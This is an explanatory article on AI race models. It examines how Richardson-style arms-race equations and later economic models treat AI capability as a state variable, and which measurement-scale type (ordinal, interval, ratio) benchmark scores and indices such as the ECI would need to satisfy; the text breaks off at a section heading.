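# Capability Indices and Benchmark Scores as State Variables in AI Race Models

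## Richardson's equations, benchmark scores and types of scale

An AI race model is a set of equations describing two rivals, usually countries or companies, each of which builds better AI partly because the other does. The central claim is usually that the more capable side B becomes, the faster side A improves. To calculate with this claim, modellers have to express capability as a number, and the choice of number is not obvious. Unlike warheads or pounds sterling, the ability to reason, write code or plan can't be counted directly. Modellers commonly use scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, or indices that combine many benchmark scores into one figure.

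### Richardson's equations

The best-known equations for an arms race are about a century old. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist better known in his lifetime for work on weather and turbulence, began them while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them for two countries, A and B, whose levels of arms at time t are x and y:

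dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first line, dx/dt is the rate at which A's level changes. The reaction term, ky, makes A arm faster the more B has, and k sets the strength of this response. The fatigue term, −ax, slows A's arming as A's own level rises, since arms cost money to maintain. Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008) suggest in *Arms Races* that this restraint works on the timescale of a parliament's lifetime, which would put a at about 0.2 per year for a five-year parliament. The grievance term, g, is a constant that does not depend on either side's arms, and Richardson let it be negative for a side that is content. The second line has the same terms for B, with coefficients l, b and h.

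Two disarmed countries would stay disarmed if g and h were zero. When both are positive, disarmament cannot last, because A starts arming again at the rate g even when x and y are zero.

The levels stop changing where both right-hand sides are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). With a and b positive, this equilibrium is stable if ab is greater than kl and unstable if ab is less than kl. To see why, suppose B adds one unit of arms. A's resting level rises by k/a, and B responds by adding l/b times that rise, or kl/ab units. Each further round multiplies the increase by kl/ab again, so the increases shrink if kl/ab is less than one and grow if it is more than one. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret the stable case as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

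For example, suppose a = b = 0.4 per year, g = h = 2 units per year, and A starts at 4 and B at 8. In a mild race, with k = l = 0.2, ab is 0.16 and kl is 0.04. At first, A rises at 0.2 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 + 2 = 2 units a year, while B falls at 0.4 units a year. If k and l are 0.5 instead, with everything else unchanged, kl is 0.25, which is more than ab.

| Years elapsed | Mild race (k = l = 0.2): A, B | Sharp race (k = l = 0.5): A, B |
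|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0, 8.0 | 4.0, 8.0 |
| 5 | 8.4, 8.6 | 22.8, 22.9 |
| 10 | 9.5, 9.5 | 50.7, 50.7 |
| 20 | 9.9, 9.9 | 172.1, 172.1 |

Only the mild race settles, at 10 units per side. In both races, the gap between A and B nearly disappears within five years because the two sides have identical coefficients. A closing gap is therefore not evidence that a race is calming down.

Richardson tried the equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce the figures, which show the four countries' combined defence budgets rising from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. Richardson assumed that the two alliances had equal coefficients and plotted each year's increase against the level of spending. The points fell close to a straight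 line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. That slope is an estimate of k − a, and a positive value means the race is unstable.

There were only four points, though, and as Smith observes, exponential growth would look the same if each country were arming for purely domestic reasons. Smith reads the later statistical work as offering limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan looked like a good case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

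Despite this, people still use the equations to organise the problem, and AI researchers are now among them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) names Richardson's work as the direct antecedent of its pair of capability equations, in which a boundary separates containment from runaway.

### Capability as a state variable

In Richardson's test, x was a country's defence budget minus its exports to the other side. Richardson subtracted exports to allow for goodwill, which meant x could be negative. But the equations don't require x to be an amount of money. Smith lists warships, warheads, missile accuracy and even plain hostility as possible readings, and counts this flexibility as both the model's strength and its weakness. The equations can easily be applied to different subjects, but researchers can also keep trying measures until one confirms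 what they already believed.

Whatever x and y stand for, they are the model's state variables. A state variable is a quantity whose present value, together with the equations, determines how the modelled system changes next. In the run above, the pair (4, 8) was enough to determine the whole future of each race, regardless of how the two sides had reached those levels. The coefficients k, a and g are parameters, which stay constant while x and y change.

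Under Richardson's equations, two rivalries with the same coefficients and the same x and y must develop alike. So if the number for a side's AI leaves out something that matters to the race, the forecast will be wrong, however well the number describes test results.

Faria and Martynyuk study a version in which both sides act on levels as they stood some time ago, so predicting the next move requires the recent history as well as the present values. By their formula, a delay of more than about 2.6 years also makes the mild race above unstable, even though ab still exceeds kl.

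Spending and computing power are much easier to count than capability. The usual reason for modelling capability instead is that it is what rivals fear and respond to. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a mechanism familiar from older research on arms races, in which one state fields or demonstrates a new capability and its rivals feel pressure to match it. Smith objects that military spending is only an input, because countries differ in how much capability they get for their money. The same objection seems to apply to AI, where two developers with the same hardware can produce systems of different quality. Some modellers still use an input in place of capability. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) assumes that a nation's total zettaFLOPS (computing speed, in units of 10²¹ operations per second) determine its AI power.

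Capability has no natural unit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI tests with rulers: a ruler measures length, whereas the tests indirectly measure abstract constructs that have no definite metric. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, raises the further concern that one AI system may beat another at some tasks and lose to it at others, in which case it might be impossible to place both on a single line from less to more capable.

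### Benchmarks, scores and indices

A benchmark is a dataset of test tasks paired with a scoring metric, in the definition adopted by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. A benchmark score, in the sense that matters here, is the share of those tasks that an AI model completes correctly. ("Model" is an unlucky word in this subject. An AI model is a trained system such as GPT-6 Astra; a race model is a set of equations.)

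GPQA Diamond, a typical benchmark, consists of 198 graduate-level science questions chosen as the most challenging of a larger set. People with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a firm that tests AI models independently, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or roughly 191 of the 198 questions.

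So the score does have a unit of a sort, since one percentage point is about two questions. It is much less clear how much capability two questions represent, and even the name of the capability can mislead. Desai and colleagues ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Rankings on two benchmarks that share a label such as "reasoning" were often no more alike than rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. This suggests that reasoning is hard to measure separately, though one number may still be able to summarise all the benchmarks.

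That one number is a capability index, estimated for each AI model from its results on many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It chose those two anchors for convenience, and the index has no maximum. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

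Artificial Analysis has its own index, which aggregates ten evaluations. GPT-6 Astra scores about 57 on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same AI model therefore has scores of 96.3, 166 and 57. These scores don't contradict each other, but a modeller can't tell from them which one to use for x.

An index also misses whatever its benchmarks leave out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six AI models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

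### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists faced the problem of numbers without natural units long before AI. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether anyone could measure human sensation, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. He proposed identifying a scale's kind by the ways all its numbers can change while the scale still does everything it did before.

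Three of Stevens's four scale types matter for race models. The fourth, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as names, as on football shirts. The AI examples in the last column are Perrier's.

| Scale | What carries meaning | Permitted change of scale | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Monotone: any relabelling that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
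| Interval | Order and differences | Affine: multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | A hypothetical capability score from a statistical model of test answers |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Length in inches or feet | Training time, energy use |

The usual hardness scale runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and a harder mineral scratches a softer one. If we square every number, we can still predict correctly which minerals scratch which. The step from 1 to 2 becomes a step from 1 to 4, and the step from 9 to 10 becomes a step from 81 to 100, but this doesn't affect the predictions because the sizes of the steps have no meaning.

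Temperature can't be treated that way. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Ratios, however, change with the scale. The number 20 is twice 10, but the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call one day twice as warm as the other. Ratios of lengths are meaningful because length has a true zero, which stays the same when the unit changes. A six-foot plank is twice as long as a three-foot plank, whether we measure them in feet or inches.

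"Cardinal" here means at least interval: a cardinal scale is one on which differences carry meaning, whether or not ratios do. (Stevens used the word more narrowly, for the numbers with which people count eggs and pennies, and counting gives a ratio scale.)

By these standards, spending and computing power are ratio quantities. A benchmark score is also a ratio quantity if it is used only as a count of correct answers, since 80 correct answers are twice as many as 40. As a measure of capability, the score is at best ordinal until someone shows that a rise from 40% to 50% reflects as much improvement as a rise from 85% to 95%.

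Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that an ECI value by itself is meaningless. In Stevens's terms, Epoch AI is claiming an interval scale but not a ratio scale.

Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, often with fruitful results, and Stevens saw no good purpose in outlawing the practice, though the averages would be wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal. Unequal steps are a bigger problem in a race equation, because it uses differences in x and y to compute their next values, so any distortion in the scale carries over into later calculations.

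## How existing AI race models define capability

Recent modellers of AI races have dealt with the missing unit in different ways. Some define capability by its role in the model, such as how long it takes to build or how much output it adds, and never consult a test. Others take published test results and insert them into an equation. (Greek letters don't carry over from one model to the next: λ, β and φ each have several meanings below.)

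### Capability as time at full speed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Its capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds:

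A_i(t) = A_i(0) + ∫₀ᵗ a_i(s) ds

If time is measured in years, the unit of capability is one year of development at full speed. A firm gains two units by developing at full speed for two years or at half speed for four. Both firms have the same top speed, whatever their chips or staff, so a follower can catch up only when the leader slows down.

A safety threshold, X, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh suggest interpreting X as the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness. Risk depends on D = A − X, where A is the capability of the leading firm. There is no danger while D is zero or less. When D is above zero, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may occur at any time, and its likelihood per year stays level or rises as D grows.

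Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α greater than β and both positive. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2 and β is 1, so an extra unit of a firm's own capability multiplies its profit by about 7.4, and an extra unit of its rival's divides it by about 2.7. The rival's capability affects a firm's profit, and the firms choose their speeds accordingly, without a reaction term like Richardson's. Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on strategies that depend only on the current values of A₁, A₂ and X, so those three numbers are the state variables.

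Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both keep to speed g, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth but brings a risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarize that risk in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk.

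When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. A firm loses more by slowing down if its rival races regardless, because it gives up (1 − g)α of growth with no offsetting slowdown by the rival. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

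Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the new capability, and it brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, where L is the length of the lag. For intermediate levels of risk, firms can then sustain pacing only if L is short enough. Benchmarks run on released AI models would therefore measure capability as it stood at least L ago.

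The model needs capability and safety to be measured on a scale with the same zero and the same unit. Suppose the leading firm's capability is 5 and the safety threshold is 4, so that D is 1 and there is some risk. If the zero of the capability scale moves so that 5 becomes 3, but safety stays at 4, D becomes −1 and the model no longer shows any risk. If both numbers move by the same amount, D stays at 1 and both firms' profits are multiplied by the same constant, which changes no decision. Switching from years to months doesn't affect the results either, as long as capability, safety and every coefficient are converted together.

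In this model, a frontier of 2 with safety at 1 is exactly as dangerous as a frontier of 5 with safety at 4, because the distance is 1 in both cases. Squaring the numbers changes the distances to 3 and 9. The model therefore needs a single interval scale for both capability and safety.

This is hard to meet with real measurements. To use GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 here, we would also need an ECI figure for the most capable AI that current safety work can handle. The profit formula also requires every equal step in capability to raise profit by the same percentage. Fudenberg and Koh relax this requirement. They show that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat of a race can sustain pacing under a much wider class of profit functions, provided that pacing pays each firm at least as much as racing. Even then, risk depends on the distance between capability and safety.

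### Capability as a chance of winning

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) presents an earlier and much simpler model, in which two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. A state can wait or deploy a version of the technology whose capability level is no higher than the state's knowledge level. The paper defines a version's capability as the likelihood that deploying it wins the competition.

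The chance of disaster depends on knowledge minus capability. A state runs the full risk if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a smaller risk if it holds back by a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's distance D with the sign reversed, but the numerical values of the levels matter far less. The levels are ordinal, so renaming them "low", "middle" and "high" would not change the results if each choice kept the same probabilities. One assumption about equal steps remains, because deploying at level 1 with level 1 knowledge is exactly as risky as deploying at level 2 with level 2 knowledge.

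Even this sparse description of capability produces surprising results. When the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little chance of winning, a closer race is more dangerous. When they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners, and the danger falls if it catches up. Making the technology somewhat safer can also raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with low hostility, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if full deployment carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys anything while one is ahead.

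This approach is difficult to use in practice because it isn't clear how to convert a benchmark score into a probability of winning a contest between states.

### Capability as productivity

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence would keep growing by itself. Sytsma models a leading and a following bloc of countries, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can. Each bloc has a technology quality, X, which multiplies the effective labour of its people and AI systems. If X doubles, the same people and AI systems do twice as much effective work.

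The model uses logarithms. The technology gap is Δx = ln X_L − ln X_F, which equals ln(X_L/X_F), so it depends only on the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means parity, and a gap of 0.5 means that the leader's technology is about 65% better. When hardware is plentiful, the gap evolves together with a deployment gap, Δz, which compares how widely the two blocs use AI:

Δx′ = φ + λₓΔx + βΔz

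Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λ_zΔz

The constants φ and ξ are temporary head starts. The coefficient β represents learning from use, and ρ represents how much better technology encourages wider use. The most important coefficient here is λₓ, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader build even better AI.

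If hardware runs short, β multiplies the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap, because a bloc can learn only from AI it has the chips to run. Another term then slows the growth of deployment, and a third equation makes the hardware gap grow with the income gap.

Under Richardson's equations, rivals with identical coefficients drew level even in the sharp race. In Sytsma's model, a lead can feed itself.

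Once the head starts have faded, and while hardware is plentiful, both gaps shrink to zero if two conditions hold:

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ

A large positive λₓ, the "intelligence explosion" case, violates these conditions. But a lead can also keep growing when both λs are negative. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario, λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The product of the λs is therefore 0.04, which is less than βρ, at 0.81. As long as hardware keeps up, the gaps eventually double about once a year.

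A lead that would be unstable with plentiful hardware can be stable when hardware is scarce. Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario has λₓ = λ_z = −0.15, β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, which would be unstable with plentiful hardware because λₓλ_z = 0.0225 is less than βρ = 0.08. When hardware limits deployment, stability instead requires λₓ(λ_h + μ) to exceed βμ, where λ_h is the hardware gap's effect on itself and μ is its response to income. With λ_h = −0.15 and μ = 0.05, the lead stays bounded because 0.015 exceeds 0.01.

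The technology quality X needs a ratio scale because Δx is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two blocs' X values. If one bloc has an X of 2 and the other an X of 1, Δx is 0.69. Adding 10 to both values keeps them 1 apart but cuts Δx to 0.09. An index without a true zero, such as the ECI, therefore can't replace X. It might replace the logarithm of X, but researchers would then have to find out how many ECI points correspond to a doubling of the work that a given amount of labour can do.

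### How RAND calibrated the feedback term

Sytsma doesn't attempt that conversion. The simulations draw λₓ at random between −0.30 and 0.50 per year. Sytsma calculates the upper limit without benchmark scores, using Eth and Davidson's estimate that software improvements double the effective computing power available to AI about every six months (*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). That is a continuous growth rate of ln 2/0.5, or about 1.4 per year.

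Sytsma then supposes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, which adds three times the present pace. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress improves technology quality and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying by the follower. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

The efficiency measure itself is sensible. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that image recognition in 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing power it had needed in 2012 to get the same results. This comparison measures progress in computing power, which has a ratio scale. It uses the test only to set a fixed level of performance, so it doesn't matter whether the test's points are equally spaced.

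However, cheaper AI is not the same as more capable AI, and Eth and Davidson say that improvements in capability are particularly hard to quantify. To account for this difference, the calculation relies on an assumption that half of software progress raises productivity. Sytsma supports this assumption with estimates that algorithms account for 40% to 60% of progress at the frontier, but those estimates measure the share of AI progress that comes from software, not the share of software progress that raises productivity.

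The 0.53 figure is also a constant rate, so it belongs in φ rather than λₓ. It is the amount, in logarithms, that the leader would gain on the follower each year if only the leader had automated its research. The model multiplies λₓ by the existing gap, Δx, so setting λₓ to 0.53 produces the intended rate only when Δx is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At a gap of 0.1, it produces a tenth of that rate.

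Both quantities are in units of "per year" because logarithms have no unit, which hides the mismatch between them. It shows when growth is counted in doublings. Doubling every six months is two doublings a year, so the same calculation gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 0.75 instead of 0.53. A genuine λₓ would not depend on which logarithm the modeller used. This does not affect the stability conditions, and Sytsma deliberately chose wide ranges because the true values are so uncertain. But it means that the share of simulations ending in a runaway lead depends partly on a limit with little empirical support.

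### Benchmark gaps as productivity

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) uses benchmark scores. It simulates economic output in China and the United States. In one version of the model, AI systems produce goods independently of people. Each country's AI output is proportional to an efficiency parameter, φ_A. If φ_A doubles, the same AI systems with the same capital produce twice as much, so φ_A is a ratio quantity.

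Qian and Liu derive the initial values from national accounts. They estimate how efficiently people worked in 2010, calculate what people would have produced in 2019 at that efficiency with 90% of the country's capital, and attribute the rest of 2019's GDP to AI. This gives 483 for China and 688 for the United States. The method would also count better schooling or management during the decade as AI.

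To represent China catching up, they keep the American value at 688 and set the Chinese value to

φ_CN = φ_US/(1 + Δ)

where Δ is the relative performance lead of American AI models. They take the data from the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford University's annual survey of the field. At the end of 2023, the American lead was 17.5 percentage points on MMLU (a broad language-understanding test), 13.5 on MMMU (which combines text and images), 24.3 on MATH and 31.6 on HumanEval (a coding test). A year later, the gaps were 0.3, 8.1, 1.6 and 3.7 points. Qian and Liu average them to get 21.7% and then 3.4%, which puts China's AI efficiency at 565 and then 665.

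The curve fitted to these values is Δ(t) = Δ₀ exp(−(t/4.27)^5.89), with t in years from 2019. It reproduces both averages if 2023 is year 4 and Δ₀ is 0.424, which is exactly the gap between 688 and 483. The curve therefore starts with a gap in GDP that the paper attributes to AI and continues with gaps in test scores, as if they were the same quantity. With three adjustable numbers and three points, it would fit well whether or not the underlying idea was right.

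The curve falls so fast that the American lead is below 0.03% by 2025, and the two countries' AI is practically equally efficient for the rest of the 20-year simulation. This raises China's AI output by 42% compared with staying at 483, for the same number of AI systems and capital. Qian and Liu report a substantial increase in China's total output, and a larger one when the number of AI systems also grows faster. Because their Δ can approach zero but never become negative, China can overtake the United States in output but not in AI efficiency.

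The trouble starts with the formula for φ_CN. It implies that φ_US/φ_CN equals 1 + Δ, so Δ has to say how many times as productive American AI is. A gap in percentage points can't say that, because it is the result of a subtraction. Suppose the best American model scores 90% on some test and the best Chinese model scores 72.5%. There are at least three ways to turn these scores into Δ:

| Reading of the same two scores | Δ | China's AI efficiency |
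|---|---|---|
| Difference of 17.5 points, treated as 17.5% | 0.175 | 586 |
| Ratio of correct answers, 90 to 72.5 | 0.241 | 554 |
| Ratio of errors, 27.5 to 10 | 1.750 | 250 |

Qian and Liu use the method in the top row, but the test results give no reason to prefer it. The ratio of correct answers is at least meaningful, but answering 24% more questions correctly doesn't imply producing 24% more goods.

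Qian and Liu also mention a gap that fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, though they don't use it to fit the curve. The gap comes from Chatbot Arena, which rates AI models by users' preferences. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the zero point is arbitrary and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win.

The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* gives the later ratings as 1,385 for the American models and 1,362 for the Chinese ones, a gap of 23 points, or 1.7% of the Chinese rating. The AI Index itself reports Elo gaps as percentages in this way. But if the platform subtracted 1,000 from every rating, its predictions would stay the same and the gap would become 6.4% (23 divided by 362). It would be safer to say that the lead fell from 103 points to 23, as Voronoi's *Comparing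 U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance* does, although points on an interval scale still can't go into a formula that needs a ratio.

### Assumed scales and unexamined measurements

| Model | Capability variable | Scale the equations need | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Accumulated development speed | Interval, shared with safety | Illustrative values |
| Stafford and colleagues | Level with a chance of winning attached | Ordinal for the levels | Illustrative values |
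| Sytsma | Logarithm of a productivity ratio | Ratio, for the underlying productivity | Wide ranges, partly from computing efficiency |
| Qian and Liu | AI efficiency in production | Ratio | GDP, then benchmark gaps |

Fudenberg and Koh, like Sytsma, choose a scale on which their equations make sense but don't say how to measure capability on it. Nagaraj and Lee, whose *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* contains the Richardson-style equations mentioned earlier, acknowledge this gap, describing their parameters as illustrative and calibration as the central open problem. Qian and Liu have real measurements but never ask whether a difference in test scores can represent a ratio of productivities.

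## What a race equation requires of its capability scale

A modeller can find out what kind of scale an equation needs by relabelling every capability value, rewriting the equation in the new numbers and checking which conclusions change. Any conclusion that changes depends on the choice of numbers, so it can't be a fact about the race itself.

Narens and Mausfeld (1992), in *On the Relationship of the Psychological and the Physical in Psychophysics*, follow Stevens in calling a relationship meaningful only if it holds under every permitted change of scale. "Twice as warm" is meaningless in this sense, even when one Celsius reading is twice another.

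Perrier notes that the tools of quantitative risk analysis work only on variables with known scale types. The same is true of Richardson's equations, as a short derivation shows.

### Moving the zero and changing the unit

Start with an affine change that both sides share, as when every reading goes from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The new values are X = px + q and Y = py + q, with p positive. Since q is constant, X changes p times as fast as x:

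dX/dt = p(ky − ax + g)

Replacing x with (X − q)/p and y with (Y − q)/p gives

dX/dt = kY − aX + pg + (a − k)q

The equation keeps the same form. The coefficients k and a don't change, because they are rates per year and don't depend on the unit of capability. But the grievance term changes from g to pg + (a − k)q, so it depends on where the scale has its zero.

In the mild race from earlier, a was 0.4, k was 0.2 and g was 2. Subtracting 10 from every capability value, with the unit unchanged (p = 1), makes the grievance term 2 + 0.2 × (−10) = 0. Subtracting 20 makes it −2. Richardson would have read a grievance term of 2 as a country's standing reason to arm, 0 as neutrality and −2 as contentment. But the race is the same on all three scales, and both sides settle at the same capability, which is 10 on the original scale, 0 on the second and −10 on the third.

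For an index without a true zero, the fitted grievance term g depends on how the scale is anchored. If Epoch AI had anchored the ECI at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, every score would be 100 points lower, and in a race with a − k = 0.2 the fitted g would be lower by 20 points a year. We therefore can't infer anything about hostility from the sign of g in such a fit.

The equation still works on such an index, though. When a and k differ, we can write it as

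dx/dt = k(y − x) + (a − k)(x₀ − x)

where x₀ = g/(a − k). The first part is A's response to the gap. The second pulls A towards the level x₀ if a is greater than k, and pushes A away from it if a is smaller. In the mild race x₀ is 10, and in the sharp race, where k was 0.5, it is −20. When the zero of the scale moves, x₀ gets a new label along with everything else, just as the freezing point of water is 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit. If a equals k exactly, the equation is simply dx/dt = k(y − x) + g. A then responds only to the gap, and g keeps its sign wherever the zero is.

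### Measuring each side on its own scale

Sometimes rivals don't share a scale at all. Two countries might test their AI models in different languages on different questions, for example. The relabelling is then X = px + q for A and Y = ry + s for B, with p and r positive, and the equations become

dX/dt = (kp/r)Y − aX + pg + aq − (kp/r)s

dY/dt = (lr/p)X − bY + rh + bs − (lr/p)q

The reaction coefficients change by factors of p/r and r/p, which cancel, so their product is still kl. Since a and b are unchanged, comparing ab with kl gives the same result, and a stable race remains stable.

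The separate values of k and l are much less informative. Suppose we halve A's unit in the mild race, so that all of A's numbers double while B's stay the same. Then k rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and l falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A now seems to react four times as strongly as B, although neither side's behavior has changed. To compare how reactive the two countries are, we need to measure both in the same unit.

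Falmagne and Narens (1983), in *Scales and Meaningfulness of Quantitative Laws*, show that the form of a law depends critically on whether its variables share one change of scale. In Coulomb's law, the force between two electric charges is proportional to their product. Both charges are in the same unit, so a new unit changes both numbers together. Under Bloch's law, short flashes of light have the same effect on the eye whenever brightness times duration is the same, and the units of brightness and duration can change independently. Rivals' capabilities in a race model can also have independent units if the question is stability, but they must share a unit if the question is who is ahead or who reacts more.

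### Keeping only the order

If the capability scale is only ordinal, as a raw benchmark score may be, modellers are free to relabel it with any rising function: X = f(x) and Y = f(y). When f is smooth, its slope f′(x) shows how much the relabelling stretches the scale around x, and the new rate of change is the old one multiplied by that stretch:

dX/dt = f′(x) × dx/dt

Take X = exp(x). The slope of the exponential function equals the function itself, so

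dX/dt = X(k ln Y − a ln X + g)

At the start of the mild race, the levels 4 and 8 become 54.6 and 2,981. A's rate of change goes from 2 to 109 per year, and B's from −0.4 to −1,192. The new equation gives the same forecasts as the old one once we convert the results back, but it is not linear. A's response to B depends on A's own level, and each extra unit of Y adds less than the one before.

Only affine changes of scale keep the equations linear. If we hold x fixed, A's rate rises in a straight line with y. It also rises in a straight line with Y only if the graph of Y against y is straight. Applying Richardson's equations to ECI scores therefore gives a different theory of the race from applying them to the exponentials of those scores, even though both scales rank AI models in the same order.

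Nonlinear equations have the same problem. Suppose a relabelling leaves the values 4 and 8 unchanged but doubles the spacing of the scale around 4. A's rate then doubles from 2 to 4, but an equation that calculates the rate from the two levels cannot give both answers for the same pair of levels. The only equation that stays the same under every relabelling is therefore one in which nobody's capability ever changes.

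Luce and Narens (1981) reject ordinal scales as too weak for measurement because even the derivative of a quantity is not invariant under the changes these scales permit. Race equations are entirely about derivatives. Ordinal data may be easier to collect, but Luce (1996) points out in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* that a weaker scale leaves the theorist with fewer options.

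### Whether the scale can dictate the equation

Scale types rule out so many equations that a modeller might be able to work out the right one from them alone. *On the Possible Psychophysical Laws*, a 1959 paper by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, tried something like this. Stevens had asked people to match sensations across the senses, such as by choosing a light that seemed as intense as a given sound. The matching physical intensities followed a power function, in which one intensity is a constant times the other raised to a fixed power. Luce argued that this result followed from an invariance principle of the kind physicists use when they analyse units.

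The reasoning goes roughly like this. Both intensities are on ratio scales, so their units are arbitrary. Let u(x) be the light that matches a sound of intensity x. If changing the unit of sound may do no more than change the unit of light, then for every positive c there must be a number K(c) such that

u(cx) = K(c)u(x)

Among continuous functions with positive values, only power functions αx^ρ meet this condition, with K(c) = c^ρ. An exponential function, for example, does not meet it, because exp(cx) is not a constant multiple of exp(x).

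Luce recalls being uneasy about this argument, even though the mathematics was correct, because it seemed to mean that Stevens could learn nothing from his experiments beyond the choice of units. William Rozeboom criticised the argument in 1962, and Luce largely conceded that the interpretation was wrong.

An equation can still hold after a change of unit if the values of its constants change with the unit. For example, the amount of a radioactive substance falls exponentially with time, not as a power function, even though time is on a ratio scale. The law still holds when the unit of time changes from years to days because the number for the half-life changes too. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, exp(αA_i − βA_j), still holds when the unit of capability changes because α and β change with it.

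In 1990, Luce revisited the problem and distinguished a change of unit, which the scientist chooses, from a change in the sound's actual intensity. The older notation had treated them as the same. He assumed that multiplying the intensity of every sound by a constant changes the intensity of the matching lights by some constant factor. This still leads to a power function, but an experiment could now prove the assumption wrong.

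The same distinction applies to AI races. If Epoch AI added ten points to every ECI score, the race would not change, but if both rivals actually improved by ten points, Richardson's equations with equal coefficients predict that each side's rate would change by 10(k − a). In the mild race both would slow down by 2 points a year, and in the sharp race both would speed up by 1. With k equal to a, their rates would stay the same. Only data on real races can show which of these predictions is right.

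Invariance is still useful alongside other assumptions. In *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'*, Falmagne and Doble (2016) derive several exact laws, including the Pythagorean theorem, from invariance and fairly weak extra conditions. In a race model, the extra conditions would have to be facts about how developers respond to each other, and those facts are missing.

### Stability near and far from equilibrium

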